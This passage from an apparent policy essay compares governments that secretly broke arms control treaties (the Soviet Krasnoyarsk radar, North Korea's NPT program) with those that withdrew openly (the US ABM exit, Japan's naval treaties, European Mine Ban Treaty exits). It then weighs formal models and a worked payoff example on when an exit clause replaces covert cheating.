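The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which is also the ground for withdrawal in the BWC. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might help to guide a nationwide defence.

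The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. Its larger building was to be about 80 metres tall and 150 metres long. American intelligence found the radar in July 1983, perhaps a year or two after construction began.

Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) summarises a later account by two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, of how the government chose the radar's site. A lawful site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper and officials could say the radar was for tracking objects in space. Savelyev and Detinov wrote that "no one, of course, could have imagined" the political trouble that followed.

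That claim is convenient for former officials, but independent evidence supports the part about cost. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) points to a secret CIA report of June 1986 that correctly concluded that the radar was for early warning and that its location was chosen to save money and be near transport. The Reagan administration meanwhile told the public that the radar might be part of a forbidden national defence.

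Moscow broke an important treaty to save money on a radar that offered little military gain. According to Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, the only American missiles that could have exploited the gap in radar coverage were on submarines in the Pacific. These missiles were an unlikely threat because they were not accurate or powerful enough for a disarming first strike.

The Krasnoyarsk radar fits poorly with the theory that governments cheat when they can hide the violation, because satellites could see the radar and Moscow could conceal only its purpose. Former Soviet officials say the government knew the site was illegal but expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality. If so, Moscow expected the radar to be detected but underestimated the penalty.

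Inside the government, officials acknowledged the breach. In a reference note of 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), whose papers also document the biological program, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Eleven months later, six senior officials signed a memo on how to settle the dispute, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (1987). They included Zaikov, Shevardnadze and Yazov, who all dealt with the biological program in 1990. As a last resort, the six suggested offering to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to use their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

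Soviet leaders thought about the American right to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and were willing to give up a half-built radar to remove that option. President Reagan wanted to build a missile shield, and Gorbachev had been asking since the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 for a promise that the United States would stay in the treaty. Because the treaty had only two parties, Soviet withdrawal would have ended it and removed the limits on American missile defenses, which Moscow valued most.

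The biological weapons papers don't mention withdrawal. Ignorance is a poor explanation, at least by 1990, because Zaikov, Shevardnadze and Yazov were familiar with withdrawal clauses. They may have thought leaving the BWC was so obviously a bad idea that nobody needed to write it down.

The Americans rejected the offer, which would have left the buildings standing. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers were split over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", according to Powell's White House memo *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end the agreement. American pressure was less consistent than the later refusal to sign new strategic treaties suggests. In March 1987 Reagan had called compliance with past agreements an essential prerequisite for future ones, but nine months later he signed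 a treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing.

Gorbachev agreed to demolish the radar station in September 1989. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman calls a similar remark from the speech dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo.

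### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, under Soviet pressure. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They may withdraw on three months' notice, and the BWC's withdrawal clause was based on this provision. North Korea put off signing the inspection agreement until the United States decided in 1991 to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. It then signed and, according to Koch and colleagues, immediately violated the agreement.

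Ford, the American assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until January 2021, describes North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. Inspectors caught North Korea doing undeclared work with plutonium, and in March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, just before the withdrawal would have taken effect. A 1994 deal promised it energy and economic aid in return for compliance. American officials later confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, and it left the treaty in January 2003.

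North Korea gave both notices of withdrawal after its cheating was exposed. As far as the record shows, the right to leave did not discourage it from cheating. North Korea used that right later, first as a threat during a crisis that ended in an offer of aid, and then to leave the treaty when it had little left to hide.

North Korea, like Germany when it rearmed, had reason to hide its program at first and reveal it later. Secrecy protected the unfinished nuclear program from sanctions or attack, but a finished bomb deters other states only if they know about it. North Korea tested one in October 2006 and another in 2009.

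North Korea faced few consequences at first for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ford writes that China kept the UN Security Council from acting until the country's first nuclear test, more than three years later. NPT members could not agree on whether North Korea had left. At their conferences, officials kept its name plate behind the chair's desk rather than display it or throw it away.

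This weak response led to several proposals to make withdrawal harder. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggested that the Security Council decide in advance to treat any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace. Alternatively, he suggested that it do this only if inspectors had already found the country in violation.

Penalizing every withdrawal gives a government that wants the bomb one more reason to stay in the treaty and cheat secretly. If only violators are penalized, a government that has complied so far can still leave freely, so it has a reason to leave before it starts cheating. Ford wants to deter nearly all withdrawals, except by a country whose survival is at stake. The Security Council has adopted neither version of Goldschmidt's plan.

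### Governments that gave notice

The United States left the ABM Treaty under the same clause that the Soviet Union had declined to use. It gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of how arms agreements last, reproduces the official explanation that other countries and groups were acquiring weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, so the United States "must develop, test, and deploy anti-ballistic missile systems".

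Secrecy would have been of little use to the United States in building a missile defence. Other countries can watch missile tests, Congress has to fund them, and a defence discourages an attack only if the attacker knows about it. The Soviet and American governments also valued the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty differently. The Soviet government in the 1980s badly wanted to keep American missile defences limited, whereas the American government in 2001 was not much worried about Russian ones. In October 2001, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, announced that the Pentagon had postponed several tests because they might have broken the treaty. Two months later, President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. The United States also gave public notice before leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020.

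The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. With two years' notice, any member could end the treaty for all members at the end of 1936 or later. Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and gave notice in December 1934.

Japan could hardly have built a larger fleet in secret, because a battleship takes years to build in a dockyard that foreign attachés can watch. It could hide details, though. Several Japanese cruisers of the treaty years were heavier than Tokyo declared. After the limits expired, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens and concealed the size of its guns, the largest afloat. Withdrawing openly revealed Japan's intentions but still let it keep some details of its ships secret. However, the notice of withdrawal warned its rivals two years ahead and freed them to build too.

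The most recent countries to leave an arms treaty openly are the five European states that withdrew from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids anti-personnel landmines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would recommend withdrawal because of growing threats from Russia (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland followed on 1 April. The Baltic states then deposited formal notices with the United Nations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Their obligations ended on 27 December 2025, after the six-month notice period, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland's ended on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian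 disarmament treaty.

The governments leaving the landmine convention wanted Russia to know. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, summarises their reasoning as wanting every tool available to prevent and counter Russian aggression, and a secret minefield can't deter an attack. They also had no embarrassing past to explain. Finland finished destroying its stockpile of a million mines in August 2015, and Poland destroyed a similar number by April 2016, according to a statement on the UN information service ReliefWeb. Finland now plans to buy a million new mines by 2028 for about €100 million. Newspapers reported the plan, including The Moscow Times in *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026).

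Humanitarian groups condemned Finland's withdrawal, which also complicates its military cooperation with Sweden, which remains in the treaty and interprets it strictly. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), finds that Finland reversed its policy mainly because the war in Ukraine had changed its assessment of how Russia fights. The study also cites political shifts in Finland and the United States, and demographic and economic pressures in Finland.

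Ukraine wanted mines more urgently than any of them but could not lawfully leave the Ottawa Treaty, because a member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. It announced instead that it had "suspended" the treaty until the war ends. The treaty has no escape clause, and Canada, the UN and legal experts say that it does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Unable to leave, Ukraine thus breached the treaty openly. It may also have breached it secretly before then, since human rights investigators had already reported signs that Ukrainian forces used banned mines around Izium in 2022.

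### France and China outside the BWC

France and China did not join the BWC until 1984. Both criticised it openly, and neither seems to have suffered much for doing so.

A government that stays out of a treaty doesn't have to give notice, as one that withdraws does, and it reveals much less about its plans, because a state may refuse to sign for many reasons. China could therefore have worked on biological weapons for years without breaking the BWC or announcing anything, and the State Department has long maintained that China did have an offensive program before it joined. For a government that wants both secrecy and legality, not joining is the best option. Because the Soviet Union was a depositary, it could not stay out without blocking the treaty that was to bind the United States.

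### The conditions side by side

| Case and outcome | Lawful exit | Visibility | More useful secret or shown | What membership offered | What the government said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, BWC: cheated | Three months' notice | Very low | Secret | American restraint, détente, a peaceful image | Denied the program; no known discussion of leaving |
| Germany, Versailles: cheated, then repudiated | None | Moderate | Secret until 1935, then shown | Freedom from further occupation | Played down breaches, then renounced the limits |
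| Soviet Union, ABM Treaty: cheated, then complied | Six months' notice | Very high | Little difference | Limits on American missile defences | Claimed the radar tracked objects in space; tried to close the American exit |
| North Korea, NPT: cheated, then left | Three months' notice | Moderate | Secret until ready, then shown | Aid, and protection from sanctions | Blamed threats from the United States |
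| Japan, naval treaties: left | Two years' notice | High for ships, low for details | Some of each | Limits on larger navies | Demanded equality |
| United States, ABM Treaty: left | Six months' notice | High | Shown | Limits on Russian defences, which it little feared | Cited new missile threats |
| Five European states, Mine Ban Treaty: left | Six months' notice | High | Shown | Reputation, easier work with allies | Cited Russia |
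| France and China, BWC: stayed out until 1984 | Not needed | Very low | Unclear | Little that they valued | Criticised the treaty |

The legal right to withdraw doesn't distinguish the states that cheated from those that left, because every violator in the table except Germany had that right. The Soviet Union could have lawfully withdrawn from both treaties it broke, and North Korea cheated for years before it withdrew.

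The value of secrecy explains these cases better. The United States and the five European countries left openly because they wanted weapons that work partly because enemies know about them. Germany and North Korea hid their weapons while they were vulnerable and announced them later. The Soviet Union never announced its biological weapons because it already had nuclear weapons to frighten its enemies. This may be why it never had a reason to stop hiding them and leave the convention.

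A state's decision to stay in a treaty also seems to depend on what its rival would do if released. In both of its violations, the Soviet Union wanted the United States to remain bound. The Americans in 2001 and the Europeans in 2025 had no such reason to stay. Russia had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the Europeans' departure did not free it to do anything new. Japan is the exception, because it left even though its notice released two richer naval powers.

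These patterns fit the Soviet biological case, but eight hand-picked cases can't establish them. The conditions also tend to occur together. The United States and the five European states that left are democracies with parliaments and newspapers that would have made a large secret program hard to keep, while the Soviet Union and North Korea faced no such obstacle. Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat. They may be right, but Weimar Germany's army cheated for more than a decade under a democracy, and Imperial Japan, hardly a democracy, gave notice that it was leaving.

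*The Irreversibility Paradox* points out that most arms control treaties contain nearly the same withdrawal clause. The only treaty compared here without such a clause is one that the victors of a war imposed by force. This comparison therefore cannot show what would have happened if a freely negotiated treaty had offered no way out, or an easier one.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* argues that more flexible agreements last longer, but a treaty can last for decades while a member cheats on it. The evidence is also thin. Of the study's six cases, it describes only the BWC as still in force and working relatively well, yet the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had the same withdrawal clause and collapsed.

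### Cheating that nobody has detected

The historical record includes every open withdrawal, because withdrawing requires public notice, but it includes only the secret violations that somebody discovers. If five governments leave a treaty to build a forbidden weapon and five others stay in and cheat, but outsiders catch only one of the cheats, a historian would count five withdrawals and one violation. The historian would then greatly overestimate how well the withdrawal clause prevents cheating.

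In 1978, the table would have listed the Soviet Union as a BWC member in apparent compliance. Even in 1988, its entry would have been disputed. The Soviet Union is in the correct row today because Pasechnik defected and the Soviet state collapsed. Researchers cannot count on such events in other cases.

The error is also larger for some weapons than for others. American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar within about two years of the first construction work, while proof of the biological program took more than fourteen. Violations that remain hidden therefore most likely involve programs that can pass for civilian work, as Biopreparat did. If more of them came to light, the link between low visibility and cheating would probably look stronger. Some states that left treaties might also turn out to have broken the rules before giving notice, as Japan did with its cruisers.

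Governments can also overestimate cheating. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British officials believed Iraq was hiding large stocks of chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had obstructed inspectors and filed false declarations, but Koch and colleagues note that it had destroyed most of its undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 war.

Koch and colleagues admit that their cases may be a skewed sample, because all four involve violations. They reply that arms agreements nobody has violated are rare. That may be true, but it doesn't solve the problem. A treaty counts as violated if one member breaks it once, which doesn't show how many other members considered cheating and decided against it.

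### Whether the right to leave ever prevented cheating

None of these cases contains the evidence that would matter most, which is a record of a government that planned to cheat, realised it could leave lawfully, and dropped the plan for that reason.

The United States in 2001 comes closest. The Pentagon held back tests that the ABM Treaty might forbid, and the United States then left the treaty so that it could run them. But the planned tests were public, and nothing suggests that anyone proposed to run them in secret. Japan had begun designing ships like the *Yamato* by 1934 but waited until its treaty limits had expired before it laid her down. The right to leave may have made waiting more attractive than cheating, but it is just as likely that Japan waited because other countries would have noticed a battleship under construction. Finland and the other states that left the mine-ban treaty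 complied until their notice periods ended, and there is no sign that they had ever planned to do otherwise.

The Soviet Union and North Korea provide clearer evidence for a weaker and less encouraging conclusion, that a right to leave is not enough to prevent cheating. That right could still have prevented some cheating elsewhere. A government that drops a secret plan to break a treaty has good reason to keep quiet about it, and historians have seldom looked for such cases. Koch and colleagues applied the same twelve questions to each of their cases, covering motives, detection, penalties and other topics, but none was about whether the violator could have left the treaty.

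## What formal theory predicts about exit clauses and secret cheating

Theorists of international cooperation also neglected the right to leave until about twenty years ago. They usually modelled a treaty as a game in which each state either "cooperates" or "defects", and "defect" covered both a government that cheats in secret and one that gives notice and withdraws. Helfer (2005) argued in *Exiting Treaties* that the two acts have very different consequences, and that confusing them hides the obvious question of why a government would ever leave in public. Monitoring of treaties is generally weak, so a government can often break one without anyone noticing.

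Helfer, an American law professor, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. From his point of view, it was natural for the Soviet Union to cheat secretly, and the puzzle is why other governments withdraw instead.

### How leaving a treaty differs from breaking it

Helfer distinguishes exit, his word for open withdrawal, from breach in six ways:

1. Exit is public. A departing state has to tell the other members, whereas a state that breaks its promises often hides the fact.
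2. Exit gives a state leverage. By leaving, or threatening to, it can press the others to change the rules or can help to set up a rival arrangement.
3. Exit is lawful. The remaining members cannot use the treaty's sanctions against a state that has properly left, or break their own promises in return.
4. Exit involves different officials. In the United States, Congress can cause a breach by refusing to fund a program, while on the usual view the president can withdraw alone.
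5. Exit has different effects on reputation. A government that seldom leaves treaties and explains its reasons should lose little standing, though abandoning a major institution may hurt it more than a single breach would.
6. The terms of exit affect the rest of the treaty. Governments promise more when they know they can get out, but they may also take the benefits and then go.

On this list, leaving has the advantages of being lawful and usually doing less harm to a government's reputation. Its legal advantages matter only if the other members are fairly likely to catch a cheat. A government that cheats undetected also escapes sanctions and protects its reputation, and it keeps the seat and vote it would lose by leaving.

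Helfer answers that publicity helps a government that wants to renegotiate. Some treaties set a common standard, such as the language of air traffic control or the width of railway tracks. Each government might prefer its own standard, but all of them prefer a shared one to none. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. If a country secretly laid tracks of a different width, its trains couldn't run on its neighbours' tracks. To get the others to change the standard, it has to threaten openly to leave. The notice period in a withdrawal clause gives everyone time to bargain before the country leaves. The United States used exit in a similar way when it left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s. It rejoined both after they had changed their behaviour.

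Other treaties, such as agreements on greenhouse gases, require every member to give something up for the common good. Under these treaties, each government gains most if the others keep their promises while it secretly breaks its own. Such a free-rider wants the others to keep complying, and they are more likely to do so if they don't know it is cheating.

### Where the BWC fits

The BWC is a treaty of mutual restraint. Moscow did not object to its terms, many of which came from the Soviet draft, and wanted the United States to keep obeying them. On Helfer's theory, Moscow therefore had no use for a withdrawal notice, which is a good way to renegotiate a treaty but a poor way to preserve it.

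Helfer's theory is complicated by his distinction between treaties whose benefits members can keep to themselves, such as lower tariffs, and treaties whose benefits reach everybody, such as cleaner air. A state that leaves a trade agreement loses the low tariffs, but one that leaves an environmental agreement still gets the cleaner air, so it can free-ride lawfully and openly. If American restraint had also benefited non-members, the Soviet Union could have left the BWC and kept that benefit.

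If the Soviet Union had withdrawn, the treaty would still have legally bound the United States to the remaining members. But the United States had the same right to withdraw, and a Soviet departure would clearly have counted as an extraordinary event that justified doing so. Cheating secretly was a safer way for the Soviet Union to keep the United States from restarting its own program.

Helfer also predicts that states have little to gain by leaving a treaty or refusing to join it when monitoring is so weak that they can violate it without being caught. The BWC, which has no inspections, is close to the extreme case of weak monitoring. The prediction holds for the Soviet Union but not for France and China, which stayed out of the treaty for twelve years when they could have joined and ignored it.

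Helfer comes closest to saying that an easy exit would reduce cheating when he calls a permissive exit clause a "safety valve". He means it for governments that would otherwise become habitual violators because circumstances or their own politics changed after they joined a treaty. Soviet leaders were not in that position, since they had approved the expansion of their program before they signed. Helfer suggests that a strict exit clause can discourage governments that are not serious about complying from joining at all. That seems doubtful for a government that plans to cheat from the start, because it doesn't intend to use the exit and so has little reason to care how narrow it is.

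A member could leave the BWC on three months' notice, but it had to explain why, which made leaving awkward. Arms control treaties are unusual in demanding an explanation, and a typical notice of withdrawal from a treaty is a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives no reasons. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a later survey of the field, reports that the most common notice periods are twelve and six months, so three months is short. A short period suits a government that wants to be free quickly. It also gives the other members less time to negotiate, and on Helfer's theory the chance to negotiate is the main reason to give notice in public.

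### Escape clauses and temporary shocks

An escape clause might seem a milder option than leaving a treaty or cheating on it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) developed the leading model of such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* to explain why almost every trade agreement lets a government temporarily suspend some of its promises.

In the model, two governments have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. In each period an unforeseen event, such as a fall in import prices, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Each government knows the pressure at home but not the pressure abroad. It can keep its barriers low, or it can raise them under the escape clause, visibly accept a penalty, and return to low barriers in the next period. If it raises them without accepting the penalty, the other government retaliates and cooperation ends for good.

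A government keeps its promise if it would gain less from protection than it would lose from the penalty. If it would gain more, it uses the escape clause and accepts the penalty, as long as the penalty is below a certain ceiling. At the ceiling, the government would do just as well to abandon the agreement forever. Above it, no government uses the clause, and the first very severe shock destroys the agreement. If the penalty is very low, governments use the clause constantly and little cooperation remains. Rosendorff and Milner prove that, with a suitable penalty, both governments do at least as well as they would without the clause.

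The penalty works because paying it shows that a government means to come back. No outside body has to enforce it. An international organisation only has to confirm to the other members that the escaping government has paid.

The record of trade agreements supports part of this. Governments used the main escape clause of the postwar trade treaty, GATT, only about 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but from 1970 they used its rules against "dumping" more than 2,000 times. Both kept imports out, but GATT entitled injured exporters to compensation for an escape and not for an antidumping duty, so Rosendorff and Milner would expect governments to prefer the duties. But Helfer, in his survey, cites later research by Pelc, who found that compensation and retaliation dwindled to a trivial role in the use of the escape clause. Governments came to rely instead on showing that their circumstances justified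 an exception, which others could dispute before a tribunal.

The Soviet Union had wanted biological weapons for more than forty years by the time of the treaty, so its motive was not a temporary shock. In the model, a government whose gain exceeds the penalty in every period will escape in every period, so it in effect accepts the penalty in exchange for a permanent exemption. Moscow would also have had to accept the penalty openly, which would have revealed that it was working on the weapons. Resuming compliance would not have restored the earlier position, since rivals would have learned what Moscow wanted and could have gone on preparing.

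A deeper difficulty is that no government in the model can cheat in secret. If one breaks the agreement without paying, the other knows by the next period and retaliates. This is a reasonable assumption about tariffs, since foreign exporters soon notice them. But it means that Rosendorff and Milner compare using an escape clause with the open collapse of an agreement. They show that an escape clause can make an agreement more durable, not that it reduces secret cheating.

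They acknowledge that arms control treaties seldom contain such clauses, and that the ABM Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles do not. They argue that voters and industries put less sudden pressure on leaders over weapons than over imports. That may be true, but war also puts sudden pressure on leaders. Ukraine's announcement that it had suspended the Mine Ban Treaty until the end of the war fits their model much better than anything Moscow did, because Ukraine faced an emergency, acted in public and implied that it would return to the treaty.

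### A worked example

Neither theory establishes how easy exit or how likely detection would have to be for a government to leave a treaty instead of cheating. A small example can show what the answer depends on. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a forbidden capability is worth 10 to a government while it is secret and 4 once rivals know about it and respond. The value of secrecy is therefore 6. Membership benefits are worth 3. The other members detect cheating with probability *p*. If they do, the government loses its membership benefits and pays a further penalty of 6, though it keeps the exposed capability. Leaving openly costs *k*, which covers lost goodwill and awkward questions. The government has three choices:

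- If it complies, it gets 3.
- If it leaves, it gets the exposed capability minus the cost of leaving, or 4 − *k*.
- If it cheats, it gets 10 + 3 = 13 when nobody notices and 4 − 6 = −2 when somebody does. On average this is 13(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 13 − 15*p*.

If leaving lowers the government's payoff by 2, leaving is worth 2 and complying is worth 3, so the government never leaves. It cheats when 13 − 15*p* is more than 3, meaning *p* is below 2/3, and complies when *p* is above that.

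If exit is free, leaving is worth 4, which is better than complying at any level of detection. Cheating is still better than leaving when 13 − 15*p* is greater than 4, that is, when *p* is below 3/5.

So free exit makes no difference when the chance of detection, *p*, is below 3/5. Between 3/5 and 2/3, it helps as its supporters hope, because a government that would have cheated leaves instead. Above 2/3, it does harm, because a government that would have complied leaves and builds the weapon openly. The harmful range is five times as wide as the helpful one. Real governments are not spread evenly across all values of *p*, so this ratio doesn't predict how often each outcome would occur, but it does show that free exit can end compliance in more cases than it prevents cheating.

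Partly reducing the penalty for leaving may achieve nothing. Cutting it from 2 to 1 raises the value of leaving from 2 to 3, which only equals the value of complying.

If the chance of detection is 50 percent, cheating has an expected payoff of 5.5, compared with 4 for leaving freely. The best single estimate from the Soviet detection record was roughly a 50 percent chance within a decade, though this was very uncertain. At those odds, leaving would have been the better choice only if the other members had offered this government a reward worth more than 1.5 for doing so.

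The size of the penalty also has a large effect. If the penalty for exposure were 1 instead of 6, the expected payoff from cheating would be 13 − 10*p*. Cheating would then be better than complying unless detection were certain, and better than free exit as long as *p* was below 9/10. The punishment Moscow actually received was light.

If the capability is instead worth 4 whether or not it is secret, a government that cheats successfully gets 4 + 3 = 7 and one that is caught still gets −2, so cheating yields 7 − 9*p* on average. Free exit beats cheating once *p* exceeds 1/3. Because secrecy adds no value here, the cheat's only advantage over a government that leaves is keeping its membership benefits, and a moderate risk of exposure cancels that advantage.

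The last case is a capability worth 10 in secret and 8 in the open, such as a weapon whose main use is to deter. Cheating is worth 13 − 11*p*. Even with a penalty of 2, leaving is worth 6, twice as much as complying. This government would therefore never comply, so removing the penalty can only lead it to leave instead of cheating.

| Value in secret, and once known | When leaving costs 2 | When leaving is free | Effect of making exit free |
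|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 4 | Cheats below 2/3, complies above | Cheats below 3/5, leaves above | Less cheating between 3/5 and 2/3; less compliance above 2/3 |
| 4, then 4 | Cheats below 4/9, complies above | Cheats below 1/3, leaves above | Less cheating between 1/3 and 4/9; less compliance above 4/9 |
| 10, then 8 | Cheats below 7/11, leaves above | Cheats below 5/11, leaves above | Less cheating between 5/11 and 7/11; no compliance to lose |

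### Why members cannot simply catch more cheats

In the first row of the table, the other members do best when exit is costly and the chance of detection is above 2/3, because the government then complies. This suggests that a treaty's designers should focus on inspections rather than exit terms, although inspections have drawbacks too.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating alone does not explain why governments avoid arms control, contrary to the common view. A government that wants others to trust it can let them inspect it. If it refuses, openness must harm it in some way.

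The model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period, the watching state either proposes a settlement of their disputes or resorts to a measure such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to try to arm. An attempt to arm may take several periods to succeed, and the watching state may notice it in the meantime. Under an arms control deal, the state that might arm receives better settlements as long as the watching state doesn't catch it arming.

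Such a deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that an attempt to arm would probably be discovered too early to be worth making. But it must not reveal so much about a state's defences that the state doing the monitoring would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. In practice, inspections reveal more than whether a state is arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only that, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, even with imperfect monitoring.

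Iraq in the 1990s is a striking case. The office responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Inspectors who learned enough to prove that the programs had ended would also have learned how to target him. He obstructed them, and American officials took this as a sign that he still had something to hide, although Iraq had by then suspended the programs.

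Democracies have made the same calculation. Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how weak its own forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept the same inspections itself. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on a narrower scheme, in which a sensor at one missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

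Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The problem is therefore important, but fear of exposing secrets was not necessarily decisive in every case. Governments that just dislike an agreement also have an incentive to cite security as their reason.

The model has no withdrawal clause, but a state can break a deal openly by shutting out the inspectors and then arming. Open defiance brings immediate punishment, while secret arming may succeed before anyone notices. The only advantage of open defiance is that the rival can no longer strike while its inspectors are still inside the country. The BWC had no inspectors, so Moscow would not have gained that advantage. A lawful withdrawal would presumably bring a milder punishment than open defiance, but it would alert rivals just as fast.

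The theory predicts that a strong temptation to cheat and poor monitoring will prevent an agreement, yet governments signed the BWC under those conditions. They probably did so because Western governments considered biological weapons useless and therefore thought the temptation was weak. The theory also concerns agreements that both sides keep. In that sense it was right, because without better monitoring the United States and the Soviet Union never had such an agreement on biological weapons.

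Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every weapon, biological or not, has some civilian counterpart, so this alone cannot explain why some treaties have inspectors and others don't. They compare 24 technologies on two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see.

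Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so they are well suited to treaties. Nuclear technology is harder to interpret, but it is separate from the rest of the economy, so governments have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Military drones resemble civilian ones, and both are widespread. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because inspectors would have to look closely at many things that governments want to hide.

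Inspectors have to look closely to find biological weapons, because the agents are microscopic and the equipment also has peaceful uses. Few military units handle these weapons, so inspections put few military secrets at risk. They mainly threaten commercial secrets, because biotechnology is used throughout medicine, farming and industry. Pfizer, for example, was anxious about its Russian visitors in 1994. This helps to explain why the BWC, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no inspectors.

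A cheating government is harder to identify when honest members also resist inspections. It refuses them because they would expose its illegal program, but it can give the same reasons as a government protecting its vaccine industry.

### When leaving replaces cheating

The worked example gives a general rule. Let *V* be the value of secrecy, *M* the membership benefits, *k* the cost of leaving and *F* the penalty for exposure. Leaving beats cheating when

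*p* > (*V* + *M* + *k*) / (*V* + *M* + *F*).

The numerator is what a government gains by cheating undetected instead of leaving: the extra value of a secret capability, the membership benefits it keeps and the exit penalty it avoids. The denominator is the difference in payoff between cheating undetected and being caught. In the first example, where leaving carries no penalty, the rule gives 9/15, or 3/5.

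Several conditions follow for open withdrawal to replace covert noncompliance:

- Leaving has to cost less than exposure. If *k* is as large as *F*, no chance of detection short of certainty makes leaving the better choice.
- The capability has to be worth having in the open. Its value once rivals respond, minus the cost of leaving, must exceed the membership benefits. Otherwise a government that gives up cheating will comply instead of leaving.
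- Detection has to be fairly likely, and more so the greater the value of secrecy.
- The government must be one that would otherwise have cheated. If detection is likely enough to make it comply, an easier exit only loses a compliant member.

The benefits of treaty membership go both to states that comply and to states that only appear to comply, so they give states that cheat a reason to stay. Increasing these benefits discourages cheating only to the extent that members can take them away from states that cheat.

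The Soviet biological program met few of these conditions, since secrecy was very valuable, open possession had little value, and detection was slow. By this reasoning, an easier exit would not have changed Moscow's choice in the early 1970s. It would have been even less likely to do so later, after years of violations had raised *k*.

The conditions also suggest that an exit clause is a poor substitute for verification. A treaty's designers are most likely to want a substitute when inspections are impractical. But weak monitoring keeps *p* low, and when *p* is low, cheating is still a state's best choice even if it can leave without penalty.

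An easy exit can also make cheating safer. The example treats leaving and cheating as alternatives, but a government can cheat first and leave once others find out, as North Korea did. Suppose that leaving quickly lets an exposed cheat halve its penalty from 6 to 3. Cheating is then worth 13 − 12*p*, which is better than complying until *p* reaches 5/6 and better than leaving at once, without penalty, until *p* reaches 3/4. Cheating was the best choice only until *p* reached 2/3 when leaving carried a penalty of 2 and did not reduce the penalty for cheating. In this version, the easier exit therefore increases cheating. That is a good argument for Goldschmidt's narrower proposal, to penalise withdrawal only by proven violators, because it would stop them from reducing their penalty by leaving.

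These predictions assume that governments weigh such probabilities and act roughly in line with the calculations. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption using laboratory games and treaty records.

### One government, several sets of payoffs

Another objection to all of these models is that they treat a government as one person with one set of payoffs. Helfer lists this among the standard assumptions of the games he criticises, and his own point that different officials may be responsible for leaving a treaty and for breaking it weakens the assumption. It fits the Soviet government particularly badly, because the military wanted the weapons, the Foreign Ministry looked after the treaty, and much of the embarrassment fell on leaders who had not made the original decision.

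In Coe and Vaynman's account of the missile negotiations, the Soviet government opposed inspections for years on security grounds. In the mid-1980s its political leaders concluded that the proposed inspections would do little harm to Soviet power, and that the military opposed them mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence.
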